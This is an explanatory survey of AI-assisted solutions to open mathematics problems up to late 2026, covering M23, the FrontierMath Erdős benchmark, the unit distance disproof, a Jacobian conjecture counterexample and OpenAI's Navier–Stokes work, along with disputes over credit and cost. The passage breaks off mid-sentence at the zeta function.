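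The M23 problem was harder to classify. It concerns the symmetries of a polynomial's roots, known as its Galois group. For example, the roots of (x² − 2)(x² − 3) are √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Exchanging √2 with −√2, √3 with −√3, or both preserves every equation with rational coefficients that the roots satisfy. Exchanging √2 with √3 does not, because their squares are different rational numbers. Counting the one that leaves every root in place, four of the 24 possible rearrangements are symmetries.

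The problem was to find a polynomial whose symmetries are exactly those of the Mathieu group M23, which consists of 10,200,960 of the roughly 2.6 × 10²² rearrangements of 23 objects. M23 is one of the 26 sporadic groups, the finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Between 1984 and 1989, mathematicians had shown that such polynomials exist for the other 25. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* rated a solution as a major advance, estimated that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried to find one, and put the chance that the problem was solvable at 95% to 99%.

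Huang, Jackson and colleagues found such a polynomial in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* (2026). The standard method counts certain geometric candidates and works when there is exactly one, but for M23 the count is never one. They therefore took the smallest available count, seven, and computed the candidates numerically. One candidate was not linked to the other six, and it led to a polynomial with whole-number coefficients of at most 14 digits. One would normally expect all seven to be linked in a way that prevents any of them from having a rational version, and they have no conceptual explanation for the exception.

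The project began in May at a workshop on AI and number theory. The six mathematicians used two Claude models and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to search the literature, write code, rule out other approaches and devise strategies for the computation. They verified the final result with ordinary algebra software, and no AI wrote any of the paper's text.

Epoch at first recorded M23 as solved by humans, because it credited AI only when AI had unambiguously supplied the core ideas. One author had said it would be practically impossible to sharply separate the human and AI reasoning, and another had attributed some of the most important decisions to the humans. On September 16 Epoch added a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve on its own, and applied it to several problems. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions in any analysis that allows only two categories.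 If M23 is one of them, such an analysis would now count it as an AI solution instead of a human one, even though there are no new facts about who did what.

By mid-September, Epoch AI's change log had listed four solved problems: M23, the Hadamard matrix and the two that Epoch had removed as too minor. The log gives no running total, and the total is probably higher than four because the log does not list the problems that received the new label.

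### Formal proofs and FrontierMath Erdős

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so a verifier has no object to inspect. Lean can check both proofs and disproofs of such statements, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two earlier projects that use Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 statements from Erdős's problems that were then in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. OEIS Open has 492 conjectures that software translated into Lean from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

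Both projects used a fixed set of problems, so a success rate can be calculated, but the significance of each success is hard to judge. The 353 statements were whichever ones volunteers had formalized, and they included fragments and variants of problems. The nine successes came from seven problems. The agent unambiguously resolved four of these and settled only some parts or a variant of two others. Whether it resolved the seventh depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The conjectures in OEIS Open are of uncertain mathematical significance.

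FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch released in September 2026, is more selective. Bloom picked its 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom had previously criticised using the website as a benchmark, because the problems vary widely in difficulty and many had been forgotten. He estimates that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre before August. The selection reflects Bloom's taste, and seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

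Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch tested in a pre-release version, resolved two conjectures, for a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

GPT-6 Astra was better than the other models at the two problems that gave it its lead. When Epoch had it repeat its attempts, it resolved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four, while the other models had each failed at both. Without the repeats, the lead could easily have been luck, because if two equally good models solved two problems between them, one model would get both about half the time.

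One of them, problem 126, is about how many primes divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set. For the set {1, 3, 5}, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, and only the primes 2 and 3 divide them. Erdős and Turán proved that for a set of n numbers, the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster than that. GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000, although both bounds involve a constant factor.

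The other, problem 74, asks whether an infinite graph can need infinitely many colours to make linked points differ, even though each finite part can almost be coloured with two. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that it could, however strictly one defines "almost". GPT-6 Astra proved that under a strict enough definition, three colours are always enough. A verifier like those used in FrontierMath: Open Problems could not have accepted this proof, because it shows that the graph Erdős and his colleagues expected does not exist.

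The 3% success rate is close to the 2.5% that Tsoukalas and colleagues achieved, and not far above the rate in the January database. AI could have improved in 2026 without the rate rising much, because the January successes were mostly on easier problems, while Bloom had chosen some of the hardest and most interesting ones left.

### The effect of the budget and of Lean

Epoch also gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts with larger budgets. These do not count toward its score. Counting every attempt, it resolved five of the 68 conjectures:

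| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, from 1931, is perhaps the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers, the largest must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture.

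GPT-6 Astra found one of its two disproofs during the official run, but the attempt cost $405, over the $300 limit, so Epoch did not count it. The attempt exceeded the limit because Epoch metered it at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of GPT-6 Astra's. With a limit of $500, the score would have been three out of 68. Larger budgets help with only some problems. Epoch completed between two and five attempts at each of 56 other conjectures, 172 attempts in total, and all of them failed. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved, compared with roughly $10,000 per success in the official run.

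The need to formalize also lowers the score. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it has a Lean proof, especially if the argument uses a known theorem that is not yet in Lean's library. The written disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but Epoch AI reports that a later formalization took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up from scratch one deep theorem that a mathematician would simply cite. The published scores do not show how many of GPT-6 Astra's 66 failures happened this way. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, a result that mathematicians would often consider conclusive.

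By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had resolved five in Epoch's tests by early September. OpenAI's October release solved many of the 17 at once, but OpenAI used a different model and its own procedure, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from a stronger model and how much from the limits of the benchmark. The models Epoch had tested by then could not have learned the new solutions, because their training data ended in June or earlier. Future models may train on these solutions, and a fair comparison will then have to leave out those 17 conjectures.

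## Open problems solved with AI up to August 2026

The first widely publicised AI solutions to open problems were existing solutions that ChatGPT had found. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem listed as open, and it named a paper that already contained the answer. According to Scientific American, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others.

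Sellke announced this accurately, describing the ten problems as "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found references he had not known about. Weil deleted the post.

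Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. That is a little harsh, since finding a paper that specialists have forgotten is useful, though it is no evidence that a model can prove something new. Scientific American reports that AI tools later helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly through this kind of search.

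Even careful counts of solved problems can include solutions that aren't new. Google DeepMind's run on 700 Erdős problems produced 13 solutions, of which Quanta Magazine counts only four as new. *From Solvers to Research* counts five, and therefore warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate.

### Problem 728 and the first new solutions

Problem 728, which GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved in January 2026, was the first for which a serious search found no earlier solution. The problem is to determine how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. For example, if a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the excess is 2, and the second product, 7,257,600, is exactly 12 times the first, 604,800. If a = 6, b = 4 and n = 8, the excess is also 2, but the division leaves a remainder. The proof shows that, for any chosen multiple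 of log n, the excess can be approximately that large for infinitely many n, even when a and b are both well below n.

The proof turns this into a question about carries in addition. The number of ways to choose m things from 2m is divisible by a prime p exactly as many times as there are carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, and adding it to itself takes two carries, so the number of ways to choose five things from ten, 252, is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof needs a number m that produces many carries in many bases at once. It shows that one exists by counting the unsuitable numbers between M and 2M, which are too few to fill the range.

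Sothanaphan records how participants in the website's forum decided that the solution was new. Erdős's wording was vague, and Kevin Barreto's first AI proof, on January 4, settled only one reading of it. The forum agreed on the intended reading and treated the proof as a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument, and Aristotle had produced a formal proof by January 6. Some people thought this version relied on a human's observation, but Barreto clarified that it did not. Finally, the participant KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for an earlier solution and found none.

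Such a search cannot rule out a forgotten solution, and the methods were familiar. Carl Pomerance had used a similar carrying argument in a 2015 paper, and said on January 11 that he could adapt it to get much the same result. AI also solved problems 729 and 401 that week, and both needed only modifications of the proof for 728.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that problem 397, also solved in January, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It describes the January solutions in general as low-hanging fruit. Another problem had earlier proofs that might have influenced GPT-5.2 Pro, but Terence Tao compared the arguments and found the model's "rather different", as The Decoder reports. He called the model's solution perhaps the most unambiguous case so far of AI solving an open problem.

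Bloom was surprised that most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups were interested in his list. By May, Barreto and Liam Price had co-authored a paper with Tao and others on problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Quanta Magazine counts it among their more significant results.

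### AlphaEvolve's constructions

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve rewrites and scores programs, as FunSearch does. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies it to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on most of them and found a better one on several.

These counts are not comparable with success rates on Erdős's problems, because a match adds nothing new to mathematics and a better construction may improve a record without settling the question. AlphaEvolve is also meant for a particular kind of problem, such as finding an object that satisfies an inequality with the best possible constant, and its designers do not present it as a general problem solver.

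### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 a general-purpose model solved a much better-known problem. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. Nine points in a row, spaced 1 apart, give eight pairs. A 3 by 3 grid gives 12, with two in each row and two in each column. A large square grid of n points gives nearly 2n pairs.

A different distance in the grid gives more pairs. In a 5 by 5 grid, 40 pairs are 1 apart, but 48 pairs are √5 apart, the length of a knight's move in chess. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 turns these 48 into unit distances. In larger grids, some distances occur even more often. Erdős used them to obtain n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant and the term c/log log n shrinks toward 0 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, there are fewer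 than n^(1 + ε) pairs once n is large enough.

OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an unreleased reasoning model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model constructed sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1, for infinitely many n and some fixed δ > 0, but did not work out a value for δ. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and got a tiny value. Sawin (2026) then sharpened every step in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* and got a far larger one.

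| Year | Who | Greatest number of unit distances, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Erdős | At least n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| 1984 | Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter | At most n^(4/3) |
| 2026 | OpenAI's model | At least n^(1 + δ) for some δ > 0 |
| 2026 | Alon and colleagues | The same, with δ ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| 2026 | Sawin | The same, with δ ≈ 0.014 |

The three results from 2026 hold for infinitely many n rather than for every n. The true exponent could still be anywhere between Sawin's 1.014 and 4/3.

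A search like AlphaEvolve's would probably never have found this result. Such a search could score sets of points by counting their unit distances, but even with Sawin's exponent, the factor n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n exceeds 10²¹. No computer could handle sets that large, so the model needed a general argument.

### How number theory enters

Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes can be factored here. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a number at distance √65 from 0, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Erdős's gain is so small because each further prime that factors this way doubles the number of choices but also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be larger.

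The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system, using number fields, which extend the fractions by roots of polynomials. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify each of its numbers. The field that contains Erdős's grid has degree 2, because each of its numbers has two parts, a and b. In suitable fields of higher degree, a single small prime splits into many factors, which provide many choices without any larger primes. The whole numbers of such a field form a grid in a high-dimensional space, and the construction projects a bounded piece of this grid onto the plane.

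One difficulty is that a combination of factors may not correspond to a number in the field. The combinations fall into classes, and dividing one by another gives a number only if both are in the same class. In an example from Alon and colleagues, the prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors in a field of degree 2f, which gives (k + 1)^f combinations for any choice of k. There are at most r^(2f) classes, where r = 510,510 for every field in the sequence, so at least one class contains at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f combinations. That class yields equally many numbers at distance 1 from 0, and their number grows exponentially with f if k + 1 is greater than r².

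The field's grid must also not become too sparse as the degree rises. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides an infinite sequence of fields for which the same r works, and a large enough k then outweighs both the classes and the sparseness. Number theorists knew the theorem well, but nothing about the original problem suggested it. Sawin explains that replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one and enlarging the grid gives Erdős's bound again, so a mathematician who tried this would have had no reason to think the choice of field mattered.

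### Verification and importance

According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the proof in one go, and people at OpenAI then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to improve the writing. Sellke and Sawhney, by then both at OpenAI, checked the argument and asked outside specialists to do the same. Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved, was soon convinced it was correct. Nine mathematicians then published their own version, which is only a few pages long and therefore easy to check.

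They agreed that the result was important. Noga Alon calls the problem arguably the best known in discrete geometry, and Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", and thought no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Litt said it was the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself rather than as a sign of things to come, although he left it to people who knew the area better to explain the mathematical context.

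Gowers and Bloom would have been more impressed by a proof of Erdős's conjecture than by the construction that disproved it. Gowers at first misheard the news and believed for an evening that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn the truth the next morning, because a proof seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer trying many constructions until one worked. Bloom also expected that a proof would have brought new geometric tools. The construction was still influential. Within weeks, Bloom, Sawin and two others used related techniques to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. That conjecture was, roughly, that the numbers in a set must have either many different sums or many different products.

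### Could an older model have found it?

Erik Hoel, writing in The Intrinsic Perspective, accepted the disproof but questioned whether it was evidence of a more capable model. He noted that the mathematician Xiao Ma had reproduced the result with the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and suggested that OpenAI might have succeeded mainly by trying many Erdős problems until it solved one.

Hoel read Ma's conversation with ChatGPT and found three hints. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one of them. Hoel thought a program could easily supply these hints. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model mattered because it made such discoveries easier.

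Gowers proposes to measure the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. For this proof, his first hint is to look for a counterexample. That hint gives more information than the one bit needed to choose between two equally likely directions, because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, had never considered trying to disprove it. If a solver thinks a conjecture has a 5% chance of being false, learning that it is false provides log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If the model then suggests eight ideas and somebody who knows the solution picks the right one, that provides another three bits.

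A program can get around this without knowing the solution. It can tell the model that every conjecture on a list has been disproved, much as Price and Barreto misled GPT-5.2 about how hard the problems were. It can also try to prove each conjecture, following up all eight ideas for both the proof and the disproof. That makes 16 runs per problem instead of one, which a company could easily afford. The number eight is invented, and a model might need many more attempts to develop even the right idea. Still, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could plausibly have found the disproof with a modest amount of extra search.

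Hoel's objection is therefore a sound reason not to infer a large jump in ability from this one result. OpenAI did compare how often its models solved the problem when given different amounts of computing, but only after one of them had solved it. The objection is weaker against tests that give several models the same problems under the same conditions, such as Epoch AI's later test of GPT-6 Astra and other models on Erdős problems.

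Hoel also asked why many more problems weren't being solved if the models needed only a hint or two. Within three months, several much-studied problems had been solved with AI.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted on X a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and credited the AI model Claude Fable. The problem goes back to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939 (Fortune, 2026). Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*).

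The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point to another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region near each point, and is negative if the map produces a mirror image. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse.

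With one variable the conjecture is true, because a polynomial whose slope is constant and not zero is a straight line. With more variables, a nonzero determinant guarantees only that points very close together go to different places. Points further apart might still land on the same spot. Aragon, in *One Tiny Map*, prints Alpöge's map, which sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

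1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can check the counterexample in two steps. The first is to take the nine partial derivatives and work out the determinant of the matrix they form. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls this a tedious but simple calculus exercise.

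The second step is to find two points with the same image. Cook gives (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2). The map sends the first to (−1/4, 0, 0), as one can see by setting x and y to 0. For the second, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the coordinates are

1. −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
2. −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
3. 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Changing the signs of x and y in the second point gives a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), with the same image, (−1/4, 0, 0). Since three points share an image, the map has no inverse of any kind. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in any higher dimension. This does not settle the conjecture in two dimensions.

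*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirmed the result with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. Finding the map was much harder than checking it. As Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains, it is easy to write down maps with a constant determinant or maps that merge points, but mathematicians had failed for decades to find one with both properties.

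The formula alone does not show how much computing the search took or how much Alpöge contributed. Ramos and colleagues say the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map. The map is therefore a weaker case of autonomous discovery than the unit distance disproof.

### OpenAI's ten results

On August 1, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that no one had made progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade. The model produced the mathematical arguments. People then used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and it formalized each argument in Lean.

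| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | New upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill space |
| Codes | Exponentially better bounds on the size of error-correcting codes |
| Sofic groups | Some groups cannot be approximated by rearrangements of finite sets |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | False: certain groups are not determined by their von Neumann algebras |
| Arithmetic circuits | New lower bounds on the work needed to compute a matrix's permanent |
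| Quantum games | The chance of winning many copies of a two-player game at once falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Finding even a rough approximation to the nearest point of a lattice is hard |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The maximum volume in every dimension |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | Growth faster than any exponential |
| Extremal graph theory | Resolution of Erdős's problems 146 and 180 |

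Some of these settle a conjecture completely, while others, such as the sphere-packing bounds, improve what was known and leave the exact answer open.

In the plane, Ehrhart's conjecture concerns how large a convex shape (one without dents or holes) can be if its centre of mass is the only point in its interior with whole-number coordinates. The square with corners at (±1, ±1) and the triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) both meet this condition, with their centres of mass at (0, 0). The square has area 4, and the triangle has area 4.5.

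The condition on the centre of mass is essential. A triangle with a very long top edge at height 1 and its tip just below (0, 0) can have an arbitrarily large area and still contain only that one point, but its centre of mass is about two-thirds of the way up. Ehrhart conjectured that the maximum volume in n dimensions is (n + 1)ⁿ/n!, which is 9/2 in two dimensions and 32/3 in three. OpenAI's model proved this for every n.

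The result on Ramsey numbers resolves Erdős's problem 183. In this problem, every pair of points in a set is joined by a line in one of k colours, and the question is how many points the set can have before some triangle must have all three sides the same colour. With two colours, five points can avoid such a triangle if they form a pentagon with red sides and blue diagonals, but six points cannot avoid one.

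Replacing each point of the pentagon with a copy of the pentagon in two new colours gives 25 points and four colours, still with no triangle in a single colour. Repeating this gives 5^(k/2) points with k colours, or about 2.24ᵏ. Erdős's problem is, in effect, to find the number that replaces 2.24 for the best possible colourings. OpenAI's model proved that no number is large enough, since for any c, there are colourings with more than cᵏ points once k is large enough.

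According to OpenAI, the tokens needed to find solutions to "these problems" cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of its Sol model. That covers all ten problems, an average of about $200 each. It excludes the later work of writing the manuscripts and formalizing the proofs, which OpenAI lists separately. It also appears to exclude the other major problems that Brown says the company tried without success. Epoch AI's figure of about $10,000 per success for GPT-6 Astra includes failures, but it comes from different problems and from proofs written in Lean.

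## Open problems solved with AI from September 2026

On September 8, 2026, five weeks after its ten results, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one before, the Poincaré conjecture, without AI. By the end of November, AI had also played a large part in proving the Riemann hypothesis and had settled half of the Yang–Mills problem.

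### How a fluid can blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. They treat a fluid as continuous, with a velocity at every point, and they include viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed. The problem is whether a fluid whose motion starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up or a singularity. A real fluid can't do this, because it consists of molecules, so a blow-up would mean the equations no longer described it.

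A much simpler equation shows what a blow-up is. If a speed v starts at 1 and grows at the rate v², then v = 1/(1 − t) at time t, which is 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and infinite at time 1. With friction added, so that v changes at the rate v² − v, a speed that starts at 1/2 falls towards zero, but one that starts at 2 still becomes infinite, at about time 0.69. In a three-dimensional fluid, viscosity similarly works against the effects that concentrate the motion, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether it always prevented a blow-up.

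Infinite speed does not require infinite energy. If a spinning region shrinks to a tenth of its width in every direction while its speed rises tenfold, it contains a thousandth as much fluid, with a hundred times the energy per litre. Its total energy therefore falls to a tenth.

Some versions of the official problem allow an outside force to push the fluid. The force must be smooth, meaning that neither it nor any of its rates of change has jumps or kinks. Otherwise the problem would be too easy, since one could apply an infinite force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex under a smooth force. The vortex spirals inward and stretches out, and its core shrinks and speeds up without limit. Several terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the required force stays smooth.

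### How OpenAI's agents found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The model ran as groups of agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can blow up.

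One of the other problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can blow up even with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean and check it.

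The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens to solve Navier–Stokes. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

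OpenAI says the prompts that passed ideas between groups drew on the agents' own results, so the staff did not supply steps of the proof. But the staff gave considerably more help than a single prompt would, by deciding when to abandon the other problems and which solution to build on.

### The dispute over earlier work

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge had shown that the Euler equations can blow up under an outside force. They had worked on the problem for about a year, using models from several companies, including OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they had a Lean-checked proof by August 22 and had planned to write it up more elegantly. They published early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster called one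 of the three papers "AI slop" and apologised for it.

Both groups relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Madrid. It combines infinitely many layers, each of which is a well-behaved solution with its own smooth force, into a solution that blows up. The difficulty is that infinitely many smooth pieces can have a sum that is not smooth. For example, each term of

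cos(4x)/2 + cos(16x)/4 + cos(64x)/8 + …

is a smooth wave, but the slopes of the waves get steeper from term to term, and the sum is so jagged that its graph has no slope anywhere. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but its force was not smooth. The missing step was to arrange the layers so that the total force stays smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, calls the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

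Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that the company had used their prompts or proofs in its own prompts. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI solved the Euler problem by quite different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says nobody looked at the pair's user data. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

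The similarity in method is only weak evidence of a leak, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the strategy and the agents could read a copy of the internet. But the rumour did prompt OpenAI to try the Millennium problems that week. The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI's staff contributed. In a statement excerpted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest*, Buckmaster says he first heard that OpenAI's proof had needed very little human input, and then learned that an entire team had worked on the problem.

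On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a Navier–Stokes solution without an outside force, which Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. A blow-up under an outside force leaves open whether one can occur without it.

### OpenAI's October release

The Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents and several million dollars. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, most of which had needed far less. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing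 AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In the prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open, according to thezvi (2026).

One result concerns the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. A pattern of hexagons does this with seven colours, and mathematicians already knew that four were too few. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a proof that five are also too few, which leaves six or seven.

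The release also includes a proof about equations with whole-number coefficients, such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The new proof extends this result to solutions in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote on October 10. An error in either result could therefore invalidate this proof.

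Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. From these shares one can work out three success rates:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any family of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

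OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, and repaired 14 others. Even if each withdrawn manuscript had contained the full solution to a different problem, the rate for full solutions would fall only from 5.9% to 5.8%. The formal statements may not all match the original problems, which is a more serious uncertainty. By November, people had found flaws in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*.

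The model's results cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to a ranking made by AI. That is 18%, twice the overall rate of 9%, which suggests that the model didn't solve only the easiest problems on the list. The share of those it attempted may be higher still, since OpenAI may not have given it all 500. An important problem isn't necessarily difficult, and the 90 may include partial solutions. But mathematicians had presumably tried harder on these problems than on most others, so neglect explains these results less well than it explained the early Erdős solutions.

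Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro costs very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts took about as long as successful ones, each result cost almost eleven times as much counting the failures, or about $1,100 to $11,000. The upper end is close to Epoch AI's figure for GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems.

OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders still can't repeat the experiment. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat claims that problems were solved with one prompt and one agent as unverified until others can reproduce them. He is objecting to the account of how OpenAI got the results, since anyone can check the Lean proofs without the model.

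OpenAI lists the result on the Riemann zeta function as an exception to its usual procedure. It has not said how much computing the result took, and a person edited the paper for readability.

### Zeros and prime numbers

For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

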